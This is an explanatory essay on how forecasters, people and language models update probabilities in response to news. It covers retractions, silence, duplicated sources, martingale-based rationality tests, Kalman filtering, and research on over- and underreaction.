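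A retraction can itself be evidence. Suppose the paper retracts 5% of its rumours about ministers who go on to leave and 40% of those about ministers who stay. The retraction has a likelihood ratio of 0.125, which lowers the forecaster's estimate from 43% to 9%, well below the starting point. But if the paper corrects only the minister's age, the estimate should not change.

Corrections may be harder to find than the errors they correct. Zubiaga and colleagues found that Twitter users most often shared early tweets supporting an unverified rumour and least often shared tweets denying a rumour. An assistant that searches only for "minister resigns" could easily miss the correction, so it should also search for denials and check whether the original article has changed.

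### Silence

In the example, a rival news agency has published nothing about the minister. If it has good contacts in the ministry, it might confirm a real resignation plan within a day 60% of the time, and a false one 5% of the time. A day of silence is then 40% likely if the plan is real and 95% likely if it isn't. That ratio of 0.42 lowers the estimate from 43% to 24%. If the agency doesn't cover politics, its silence has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate.

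Counting only the sources that support a claim can be very misleading. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example with a prior of 20% and sources that each support a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The claim's probability is 39% if two of three sources support it, but only 0.1% if two of six do. These figures hold only if all the sources looked into the question and judged it independently. Six newsrooms waiting for the same press conference are silent for the same reason, so a forecaster should treat their silence as roughly one source's silence.

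A lack of confirmation or denial also becomes more informative with time. In the Twitter study, the median true rumour took about two hours to resolve, and the median false one took more than 14. So after two hours, about half the true rumours and most of the false ones were still unresolved. The researchers report that the vast majority of true rumours were resolved within five hours. If one in ten true rumours was still unresolved after 14 hours, compared with about half of the false ones, silence at that point would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. A rumour that started with a 70% probability of being true would fall to about 32%.

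These times are only a rough guide. They leave out rumours that nobody ever settled, and they come mostly from shootings and other public emergencies, where officials speak quickly. A minister's private plan to resign could be real and stay unconfirmed for weeks.

### Whether models notice who is speaking

Language models often do not give better sources more weight, although the calculations so far have assumed a forecaster who does. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a named news site had given a particular figure and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in the model's answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

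Newer and larger models, including GPT-5, were no better at this, although they were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that larger models generally follow Bayes' rule more closely. Evidently, a model can be good at weighing evidence and still fail to consider where it came from, as people can.

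The models had some information about the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate a source's reliability before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with expert ratings, and the correlation between reliability and the size of the change rose to 0.09. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a source's answer more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. An assistant's developer could therefore supply each outlet's record alongside its article, instead of relying on the model to recall it from the outlet's name.

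Telling a model to ignore a bad source is less dependable. *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to summarise a pair of articles and disregard the unreliable one. When the reliable article came from Reuters and the other from an unknown source, the latter still influenced 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries.

### When more news makes a forecast worse

A model that treats every article as strong evidence will tend to forecast higher probabilities as it reads more articles. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found this pattern in small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which forecast 500 questions with known outcomes. The mean forecast was 20% for questions where the system retrieved no articles and 46% where it retrieved three to five. Some of that gap may arise because likelier events get more coverage. But turning retrieval on for the same 500 questions also raised one model's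 average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened.

The model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored about 0.127. The articles contained some useful information, since they made the model slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. But its forecasts also rose overall, which hurt its score more than the better ranking helped. News mostly covers things that might happen, and reports that a company could fail are common even for companies that survive.

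Publisher labels made almost no difference. The same set of articles moved the average forecast by 21.5 points under the names of major news agencies, 21.2 under those of obscure sites and 21.4 under those of the most frequent outlets in the collection. Because the articles were fabricated, the test also shows that someone could shift a forecast by planting false stories online, without imitating a respected publisher. Lu and Zhang recommend corroboration from sources whose origin the system can verify.

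Larger models have some of the same problems. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 prediction-market questions, with and without up to ten news snippets. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it switched to yes with 65% confidence. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. They also describe recency bias, in which a model changed a correct no to yes on whether the S&P 500 share index would close above 6,050 on 13 June after reading that the index was "flirting with 6000".

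| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

*Averages of the four models' published results, with 25 questions per subject.*

With news, GPT-5 went from 94 correct answers to 99, while the other three models each got three to six fewer right. Differences this small could be due to chance. Accuracy is the safer measure because some of the study's Brier scores are inconsistent with the models' answers. GPT-4.1 got 22 of 25 geopolitics questions right without news, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.34 if it gave each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, yet the study reports 0.40.

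For the small models, Lu and Zhang found a partial fix. Their system made one forecast from each article and one with no article, then took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, still worse than the 0.159 the model achieved without any news. It helped because each forecast used at most one article, so the number of articles alone could not raise it, and one alarming story could not move the median far. Five copies of a rumour produce five similar forecasts, and their median stays close to what one copy would justify.

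Unfortunately, the median treats real confirmation the same way. If five reporters independently learned that the minister was leaving, and each report alone justified a probability of 43%, the median would still be 43%, although the correct answer is 98%. A better procedure would be to group the reports by origin, estimate one likelihood ratio for each group, and multiply the ratios.

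## What a rational series of updates looks like

Checking a single update requires knowing the likelihood ratio, but researchers can test a record of many updates against Bayes' rule using only the forecasts and the outcomes. The rule restricts how a forecaster's probabilities can change over time, whatever the news is.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

The forecaster in the minister example starts at 20%. The rumour surfaces in 14 of the 100 imagined versions of the quarter and raises the forecast to 6/14, or 43%. In the other 86, the forecast falls to 14/86, or 16%. Weighting each future forecast by how often it occurs gives

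$$0.14 \times \tfrac{6}{14} + 0.86 \times \tfrac{14}{86} = 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20$$

which is where the forecaster started. The news only sorts the 20 versions in which she leaves into two groups, so their total can't change. More kinds of news would mean more groups but the same total.

This is the *martingale property*: a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals the present one. If $p_t$ is the forecast at time $t$,

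$$E[p_{t+1} \mid p_1, \ldots, p_t] = p_t$$

Anyone who expected to be at 30% next week, on average, would already have a reason to say 30% today.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that a series of forecasts is calibrated if and only if it forms a martingale once the outcome is added at the end. Their definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one. It requires events to happen as often as the latest forecast implies, even among questions with the same earlier forecasts.

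Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that the minister will leave at 20%, then raises it to 43% after the rumour. The prime minister then publicly praises her, which is half as likely if she is leaving as if she is staying. By then the forecaster has forgotten the rumour, so updates from 20% instead of 43% and arrives at 11%. If praise is equally common with and without a rumour, about 11% of all praised ministers leave, so an ordinary calibration check would not reveal the error. But among ministers whose forecasts went from 43% to 11%, 27% leave.

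### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns the martingale property into a test that compares two quantities. *Movement* is the squared change in a forecast, so going from 20% to 43% is a movement of 0.23², or 0.053. *Uncertainty* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the forecast probability. It peaks at 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It is also the Brier score a calibrated forecaster can expect.

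For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast changes from $p$ to $q$, then

$$\underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{movement}} - \underbrace{[\,p(1-p) - q(1-q)\,]}_{\text{reduction in uncertainty}} = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

Multiplying out both sides confirms this. The forecaster already knows $p$, so $2p-1$ is fixed, and $p-q$ averages zero by the martingale property. The left side therefore also averages zero.

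In the minister example, the forecast rises by 22.9 points with probability 0.14 and falls by 3.7 points with probability 0.86, for an average movement of 0.0085. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.16 to 0.1515. Because it only has to fall on average, the rumour can still raise it, in this case from 0.16 to 0.245.

The equality holds for each update, so it also holds for their sum. Uncertainty will reach zero on 31 March, when everyone will know the answer. Expected movement over the quarter is therefore 0.16, whether the news comes as one announcement or a hundred minor reports.

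### Two forecasters and one minister

Suppose two forecasters followed the story, and the minister stays. The second forecaster counted the newspaper's rumour and its four copies as five independent reports, then learned on the day of the denial that all five had the same origin.

| Event | Careful forecaster | Forecaster who counted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 20% | 20% |
| The rumour and its four copies | 43% | 98% |
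| Her office's denial | 27% | 27% |
| Several quiet weeks | 10% | 10% |
| 31 March, still in office | 0% | 0% |
| **Total movement** | **0.12** | **1.15** |

The second forecaster's movement is about seven times the initial uncertainty of 0.16, but a single path can't establish that this forecaster is irrational or that the careful one is slightly slow to update. If the minister had resigned after the careful forecaster reached 10%, the last update would have been 90 points and the total movement 0.92. A rational forecaster who got no news and stayed at 20% until the end would have a movement of 0.64 if the minister left and 0.04 if she stayed. Neither is close to 0.16, which is their average when weighted by the probability of each outcome.

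A very large movement is still suspicious. Movement is never negative, so if it averages 0.16, it can reach 1.15 at most 14% of the time. In the manuscript of their article, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) also derive a stricter limit for rare cases. For a forecast that starts at 20%, a Bayesian's movement exceeds about 2.2 at most 5% of the time, so even the second forecaster would pass. The real evidence of a mistake is the copying, which the test doesn't account for.

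Averaging over many questions removes most of this luck. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the standard statistical version of their test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A Bayesian who starts each question at 20% would need about 19 questions to reach that total.

### What real forecasts show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to people, a betting market and an algorithm.

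| Forecasts | Movement ÷ reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 3,408 people forecasting 291 world events, 2011–2014 | 1.20 |
| Betfair odds during 286,257 sports events | 1.05 |
| Fangraphs' win probabilities for 11,753 baseball games | 0.93 |

The people's forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Moving too much seems to be a lasting trait, since people who did it in the first half of a year tended to do it again in the second. Most hadn't entered a final forecast of 0% or 100% once the answer was known, so the researchers added one. Without it, the excess was 32%.

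Betfair's ratio fell to 1.01 when the researchers removed very small trades, but a ratio can be near 1 because opposite errors cancel out. The market overreacted early in events and underreacted later. The Fangraphs algorithm estimates a team's chances from how often teams in similar situations won over roughly the previous ten years. Its estimates moved slightly too little, perhaps because the game had changed since then.

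Excess movement also isn't enough to identify its cause, which can be giving new evidence too much weight or forgetting old evidence. Augenblick and Rabin simulated both errors with 20 clues, each 75% reliable. A forecaster who raised every likelihood ratio to the power 1.25, which would turn the rumour's 3 into 3.9, moved 27% too much. A forecaster who weighed each clue correctly but raised the prior odds to the power 0.75 at each update moved 144% too much. This second error would turn prior odds of 0.25 into 0.35, a small change in a single update, but every update discards a little more of the earlier evidence.

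### Predicting updates from earlier beliefs

Another test of the martingale property asks whether a forecast predicts its own next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to many updates:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \epsilon$$

Here $b$ is the earlier belief, $\Delta b$ is the update and $\epsilon$ is whatever the line doesn't explain. For a rational forecaster, the slope $\beta_1$ should be zero.

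Suppose a forecaster's 80% forecasts fall to 76% on average, while the 20% forecasts rise to 24%. The slope of the change against the original forecast is −0.13, a sign that the forecaster overreacts and then retreats. If the 80% forecasts instead rise to 84% and the 20% forecasts fall to 16%, the slope is +0.13. He et al. call this pattern *belief entrenchment* and found it in most of their experiments with language models.

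The slope misses some errors. If a model adds 5 points to every forecast whenever it reads the news, its slope is zero, although its updates are perfectly predictable. The movement test would detect this on a set of unlikely events, because the forecasts keep moving towards 50%. But that test can't detect errors in updates that start at 50%, where $2p-1$ is zero. A forecaster who went from 50% to 75% on every question would show no excess movement on those updates.

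As with calibration, forecasters who ignore the news altogether can pass both tests, so researchers need to look at accuracy as well.

### Random error looks like overreaction

A language model might forecast 18% and then, a minute later, 23% for the same question, with no news in between. Both tests wrongly count this random error as overreaction. A forecast that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, and one that is too low by a higher one, which is the same pattern that overreaction produces.

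Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, give formulas for the size of the bias. Let each stated probability equal a rational belief plus an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $V$ be the variance of the rational beliefs across the data. Then:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{excess movement per update} = 2\sigma^2$$

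If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the beliefs have a standard deviation of 20, the slope is −0.06. The errors add 0.005 to movement with each update, so ten updates add 0.05, nearly a third of the 0.16 that a question starting at 20% should produce. A forecaster therefore appears more irrational when researchers ask more often.

The bias is smaller if the errors shrink near 0% and 100%, as they must to average zero there. Augenblick and Rabin simulated errors of this kind, about 5 points at a belief of 50%, and found that movement over 20 clues was 8% too high. They considered it implausible that errors were large enough to explain the excess in their human data, which would have required a standard deviation of 13 points at 50%. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found a far larger excess in people's expectations about their wages, where movement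 was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error is unlikely to account for all of it.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the forecast before the earlier one to predict the update, since its random error plays no part in that update. For movement, they estimate the error from consecutive changes. An answer that is 5 points too high by chance produces an artificial rise followed by an artificial fall, so a tendency for changes to reverse reveals how much noise there is. They tried both corrections on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy answers:

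| Test | Before correction | After correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.035 | +0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement | +0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

The movement correction may be too large when the forecaster is irrational. Someone who overreacts to a headline and retreats the next day also produces a rise and then a fall in the forecast, and the correction would treat some of that as noise. Even after the correction, Akke and colleagues found that five language models overreacted to the results of chemistry and biology experiments. Noise can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found either, because noise lowers the slope.

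With a language model, researchers can also measure the noise directly by repeating a question without adding any news. Averaging ten independent answers would cut $\sigma^2$ to a tenth. But users usually see only one answer, so unstable answers are a fault even when the model weighs news correctly.

### Why good forecasts drift

Good forecasts often move slowly in one direction for weeks. This is consistent with the rule that updates should be unpredictable, because the martingale property requires only that the average expected change be zero. The most likely change can be a small fall, provided that a less likely rise is large enough to balance it. People who take a slow drift as a sign of slow thinking may therefore be wrong.

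Questions with deadlines nearly always work this way. Suppose the minister is equally likely to resign on any day that she is still in office, and that no other news arrives. A 20% chance over 90 days means a daily chance, or *hazard*, of about 0.25%. If $d$ days pass without a resignation, the probability that she leaves in the remaining time is

$$1 - 0.8^{(90-d)/90}$$

| Days without a resignation | Probability that she leaves by 31 March |
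|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 30 | 13.8% |
| 45 | 10.6% |
| 60 | 7.2% |
| 80 | 2.4% |
| 90 | 0% |

On 1 January, the forecaster can predict that the next day's forecast will probably be about 0.2 points lower. But there is a 1-in-400 chance of a resignation that day, which would raise the forecast by 80 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel exactly, so lowering the forecast in advance would be a mistake.

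If she stays, total movement for the quarter is only about 0.0004, spread over 90 tiny falls. If she resigns, it is around 0.8. She resigns in one quarter out of five, so the average is again 0.16. Someone who treated the 90 updates in a single quiet quarter as independent observations would wrongly conclude that the forecaster moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb therefore uses total movement instead of the number of updates.

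Quiet days should lower the forecast only to the extent that the minister might have left on them. If she is sure to stay until she presents her budget on 15 March, quiet days in January are no evidence about whether she will leave afterwards, and the forecast should stay at 20%.

Forecasts can also drift without a deadline. A forecaster who gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election should expect the evidence to favour that party more often than not. The next batch of polls might have a two-thirds chance of raising the forecast to 65% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 50%, so the expected forecast is still 60%.

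Researchers can tell justified drift from sluggish updating by checking calibration at each stage. Among many similar ministers still in office after 45 days, about 10.6% should leave before the deadline. If only 5% leave, the forecasts are falling too slowly, and if 20% leave, too fast.

### How far to move when the world keeps changing

The martingale property limits total movement but not the size of each step. A forecaster who starts at 20% and moves only in 10-point steps should make 16 updates on average before reaching 0% or 100%. With 1-point steps, the average is 1,600. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, an essay about forecasts of an AI catastrophe, argues that a steady flow of evidence should produce 1-point updates in most weeks. It contrasts this with a model in which no evidence arrives until the catastrophe happens or ten years pass. Both patterns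 are compatible with the martingale property, so the right step size depends on how evidence arrives.

For a quantity that keeps changing, a standard engineering method called the Kalman filter gives an exact answer under simple assumptions. Suppose a newspaper polls government MPs every day on whether they support the finance minister. Her true support changes by a random amount each day, with variance $Q$, and each poll has a random error with variance $R$. The forecaster updates by moving part of the way to the new poll:

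$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times (\text{poll} - \text{old estimate})$$

The fraction $K$ is the *Kalman gain*. If $P$ is the variance of the forecaster's error just before the poll, the best choice is $K = P/(P+R)$, which gives the poll more weight when the old estimate is less reliable. The poll reduces the variance to $(1-K)P$, and the next day's change in support adds $Q$. Eventually the two effects balance, so that $P = (1-K)P + Q$. Combining the equations gives

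$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{Q}{R}$$

The gain therefore depends only on how fast the world changes relative to how noisy the reports are.

| $Q/R$ | Gain | Update when the poll is 10 points above the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 0.62 | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 0.92 | 9.2 points |

If the polls have a typical error of 3 points and her support typically changes by 1 point a day, $Q/R$ is about 0.1 and the forecaster should move roughly a quarter of the way to each new poll (a gain of 0.27). If her support typically changes by 3 points a day instead, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster should move more than halfway (a gain of 0.62). A forecaster who used the higher gain in the first case would keep having to reverse earlier updates, while one who used the lower gain in the second would lag behind and make one update after another in the same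 direction.

These figures apply to her level of support, so the forecaster still has to work out how support affects the chance that she leaves. A drop from 55% to 45% could matter much more than one from 90% to 80%.

If the quantity can't change, as with the number of MPs who signed a letter against her last week, $Q$ is zero. With equally reliable, independent reports and no other information, the gain shrinks with each report, from a half for the second to a tenth for the tenth.

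A crisis can call for larger updates because support starts to change faster. If $Q$ rises tenfold overnight, taking $Q/R$ from 0.1 to 1, the best gain for the next poll jumps from 0.27 to 0.56. But early reports in a crisis are often less reliable. If $Q$ and $R$ both rise tenfold, the best gain for the next poll drops to 0.11, because yesterday's estimate came from better polls, and then climbs back towards 0.27. In that case, a forecaster should at first move less in response to each report than before the crisis.

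## When people react too little and when too much

Bastianello and Imas (2025) note in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that psychologists who test people with evidence in a laboratory usually find underreaction, while economists who study forecasting surveys more often find overreaction. One reason is that the evidence differs between the two settings. People usually revise their beliefs in the right direction but adjust too little for how informative the evidence is, so they tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

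### Urns, coins and first impressions

The laboratory work goes back to the psychologist Ward Edwards and others in the 1960s. The standard experiment uses two bags of coloured chips, perhaps one 70% red and the other 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws some chips and asks how likely it is that they came from the mostly red bag. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so eight reds and four blues should raise someone's estimate from 50% to 97%. Edwards (1968) reported that people revise too little in tasks like this, and called it conservatism.

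Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the opposite in 1971: researchers were far too confident that results from small samples would replicate. In 1992, Tversky and Dale Griffin proposed that one bias explains both findings. They argued that people respond mostly to the *strength* of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, rather than its *weight*, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is strength and the credibility of the writer is weight.

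Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate this with a coin that lands either 70% heads or 70% tails. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence that the coin favours heads than getting four in five, though it looks weaker. Only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is four in the first case and three in the second. From even odds, the first result justifies 97% confidence that the coin favours heads, and the second 93%. People underrate large samples with moderate proportions, which Edwards's participants typically saw, and overrate sizeable effects in small samples, which the researchers in the 1971 study were judging.

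Griffin and Tversky also tested this outside games of chance. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted how they and the stranger would each play a game in which players could cooperate or exploit each other. They were about as confident about the stranger (83%) as about themselves (84%), but they were right only 68% of the time about the stranger, compared with 81% about themselves. The students treated a strong impression from a short interview as better evidence than it was.

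### Detecting a change

News often suggests that something has changed, so a forecaster also needs to consider how likely a change was beforehand. Massey and Wu tested this with 40 participants. A computer started with a mostly red bin and drew ten balls, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that it had switched. The screen always showed them the chance of a switch and the contents of both bins.

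The researchers then worked out which values would best explain the answers:

| | Shown on screen | Implied by the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| | 3 | 2.8 |
| | 9 | 5.6 |
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% | 3.4% |
| | 5% | 5.8% |
| | 10% | 7.1% |
| | 20% | 10% |

*Calculated from the parameters that Massey and Wu fitted to the median answers.*

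Participants behaved as if the settings were much more alike than they were. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people attend to the signal and neglect the system that produced it. It makes overreaction most likely in stable settings with noisy signals, and underreaction most likely in unstable settings with precise signals. The best Kalman gain is low in the first case and high in the second, and people seem to vary theirs too little.

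In a second experiment, the researchers chose the balls so that the correct final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. This ruled out the possibility that answers fell short only because they could not go above 100%. People's answers were still too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones. The pattern held in most comparisons for 29 of the 32 participants.

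A third group had to predict the colour of the next ball. On average, they first bet on blue when the true chance that the bin had switched was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, and 90% in the most unstable and precise one. In either setting, a perfect reasoner would bet on blue as soon as the chance passed 50%.

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports the same pattern in a later experiment. People overestimated the chance of a switch when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. They also overestimated the strength of weak evidence and underestimated the strength of strong evidence.

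### Where the error changes sign

If people overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence, they should judge evidence of some intermediate strength correctly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) looked for that strength in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. Earlier laboratory studies could not find it because they had hardly tested weak evidence. Among studies in a major review that gave people a single signal with two possible values, none used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

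Augenblick and colleagues told 500 people about two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. The computer chose a deck at random and showed one card, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. Depending on the question, the card pointed to the right deck between 50.5% and 95% of the time. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the card was right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

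Strength here means $S$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. The average perceived strength closely followed

$$\hat S = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

An exponent of 1 would mean people responded in full proportion to the strength of the evidence, and an exponent of 0 would mean they treated all evidence alike. The rumour about the finance minister has a likelihood ratio of 3, which the formula converts to a perceived ratio of about 2.6. A forecaster starting at 20% would move to 39% instead of 43%.

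The researchers explain this without assuming that people are careless. Someone who sees a spade knows which way to move but has only a rough idea of how far. It is sensible to adjust a rough estimate towards the strength of a typical signal, which makes weak evidence look stronger and strong evidence weaker. If this is right, people with rougher estimates should make larger errors. The effect was indeed larger among participants who were less consistent, had less practice at the task, scored lower on a reasoning test or followed the news less. When the card carried no information, 96% of participants correctly stayed at 50%, so the overreaction was not simply an urge to change the number.

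The typical strength appears to depend on the subject. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each of a series of made and missed shots. A basket affects the chance of winning only a little in the first quarter and much more in the fourth. Compared with a calculator based on past games, fans gave shots about 1.6 times the correct weight in the first quarter and less than two-thirds of it in the fourth. The fitted crossover from overreaction to underreaction was at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The card players would therefore overweight evidence with a ratio of 1.5, while the fans would underweight it, so a forecaster can't assume that 1.8 applies to headlines.

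Augenblick and colleagues applied the movement test to markets and found the same reversal. Betfair's odds moved too much early and too little late in each of five sports. Their estimates imply that over a short stretch of play with no useful information, the market's probability would rise by about 3 percentage points and fall back. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired, then slightly too little. The researchers could not observe how informative each piece of news was, so they used the time remaining as a stand-in. Because excess movement can have other causes, the markets are weaker evidence than the experiments.

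### Individuals overreact while the average underreacts

Surveys of professional forecasters pose a different problem, because researchers rarely know what news each forecaster saw. They can still check whether a change in someone's forecast predicts the error that remains. Let $F_1$ be the earlier forecast of, say, next year's inflation, $F_2$ the revised forecast and $x$ the outcome:

$$\underbrace{x - F_2}_{\text{error}} = \alpha + \beta\,\underbrace{(F_2 - F_1)}_{\text{revision}} + \epsilon$$

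For a rational forecaster, $\beta$ is zero. If it is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than even the revised forecast after upward revisions, so the revisions were too small. If it is negative, the revisions were too large.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) ran this regression on the average forecast and found a positive slope, which indicates underreaction. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020) ran it on individual forecasters and mostly found a negative slope, which indicates overreaction. The two results are compatible because forecasters don't all have the same information.

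Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and news arrives that justifies raising the forecast to 3%. Half the forecasters see it and overreact, raising their forecasts to 3.5%. The other half miss it and stay at 2%. Inflation turns out to be 3%.

| | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who saw the news | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Forecasters who missed it | 0 | +1.0 |
| Average forecast | +0.75 | +0.25 |

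If bad news is equally common and produces the same numbers with the signs reversed, the regression gives a slope of −1/3 for individuals and +1/3 for the average. The individual slope is negative because every forecaster who reacted overreacted, and the average slope is positive because the average forecast still moved too little.

A crowd forecast used as a reference can react too slowly if half the crowd has not yet read the morning's news.

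Random error may also explain some of the apparent overreaction by individuals, since it pushes this slope below zero, as it does the slope in the martingale test. Averaging many people's forecasts removes most of that error.

Bastianello and Imas add that survey forecasters underreact more when the forecast horizon is short or the quantity changes slowly, and overreact more when the horizon is long or changes soon fade. Augenblick and colleagues suggest signal strength could explain this too. Short-term interest rates are very persistent, so a rise today is strong evidence about next quarter's rate, and forecasters underreact to it. A jump in a quantity that soon returns to normal is weak evidence about next year's value.

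### Numbers and stories in the stock market

Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, looked for cases where share prices reacted too little or too much to news. They used 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026. The articles came from a commercial news product made by the employer of two of the researchers. Language models labelled each article by subject and as good, bad or neutral for the company. The researchers then grouped articles from the same day about the same stock and subject into 1.68 million events, which they compared with prices.

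If a price keeps moving in the direction of the news for weeks afterwards, the market probably underreacted at first, and if it moves back, the market probably overreacted. But the raw prices were misleading, because they made it look as if the market had overreacted to good news and underreacted to bad. From the sixth to the twentieth trading day after the news, stocks lost about 0.6% relative to the market whether the news was good or bad.

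To correct for this, Kargarzadeh and colleagues measured how stocks of similar size performed after 364,405 events with only neutral coverage. These stocks had also fallen behind the market, and subtracting their average return left almost no drift after either good or bad news as a whole. Stocks with no recent news showed a similar decline, so publicity was not the main cause. The researchers' simple adjustment for market movements had probably left the decline in the data.

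Differences between subjects remained after the subtraction:

| Subject of the news | Later drift in the direction of the news |
|---|---|
| Dividends and other payments to shareholders | +0.35% |
| Earnings results | +0.22% |
| Company guidance about future results | +0.13% |
| Analysts' ratings | +0.10% |
| Competition | −0.17% |
| Product launches | −0.18% |
| Changes of leadership | −0.18% |
| Commentary on the wider economy | −0.34% |

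*Drift from the sixth to the twentieth trading day, after subtracting the average for stocks of similar size with neutral coverage.*

Kargarzadeh and colleagues conclude that "markets underreact to numbers and overreact to stories". Only the results for shareholder payments, earnings and economic commentary clearly remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 17 subjects at once. When the comparison uses neutral news on the same subject, the estimate for shareholder payments shrinks and the estimate for product launches changes sign.

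The slogan also overstates the results. Across all articles, prices showed no later drift after those with specific figures and partly reversed after those without them. Prices may react too little to earnings reports because the reports are unusually informative about a company, not because they contain numbers. The study did not measure how informative each subject was, so its results fit the signal-strength account but don't really test it. The errors are also small. Prices had already moved about 1.4% in the direction of earnings news by the end of publication day, and the later drift added only 0.2%.

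### Is informativeness the whole explanation?

The experiments give good evidence that people adjust too little for how informative a signal is. The experiments are less helpful for predicting whether someone will overreact in a particular case, because other things can shift all the answers up or down.

Whether people react too little or too much also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying state but overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. Signal strength cannot explain this, because the signals were identical. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different shortcuts for the two tasks. The same person might therefore react too little to a report when judging whether the finance minister has lost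 the prime minister's support, and too much when predicting how she will do in the next confidence vote.

Whether people react too little or too much also depends on the form of their answer. When Massey and Wu's participants stated probabilities, their updates after a blue ball were too small in 11 of the 12 settings. When they only predicted a colour, they changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect reasoner would. People can adjust a stated probability slightly, which they can't do when their only options are to keep their chosen colour or switch.

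People also seem to treat corrections differently from other evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2024) in which people underreacted to strong signals and underreacted even more when those signals were retracted. A retraction should undo exactly what the original signal did, so the two are equally strong and signal strength cannot explain the difference. A reader who responds to breaking news this way will still be partly influenced by every story that is withdrawn.

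Augenblick and colleagues also assume that people notice the evidence and know which conclusion it supports. Someone who scrolls past a weak headline doesn't overreact to it. If the minister cancels a foreign trip, a reader may not know whether that makes her departure more or less likely. The theory then predicts that the reader will underreact, staying too close to their original estimate. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) gives attention a larger role. In its model, people notice the most salient features of a situation and process them imprecisely, and overreaction becomes more likely when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy.

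### Vivid headlines and dull ones

None of these experiments compared a vivid news story with an equally informative dull one. Griffin and Tversky's work comes closest, since an extreme proportion in a small sample is striking much as a dramatic anecdote is. Extending the results to headlines is reasonable, but it remains a prediction.

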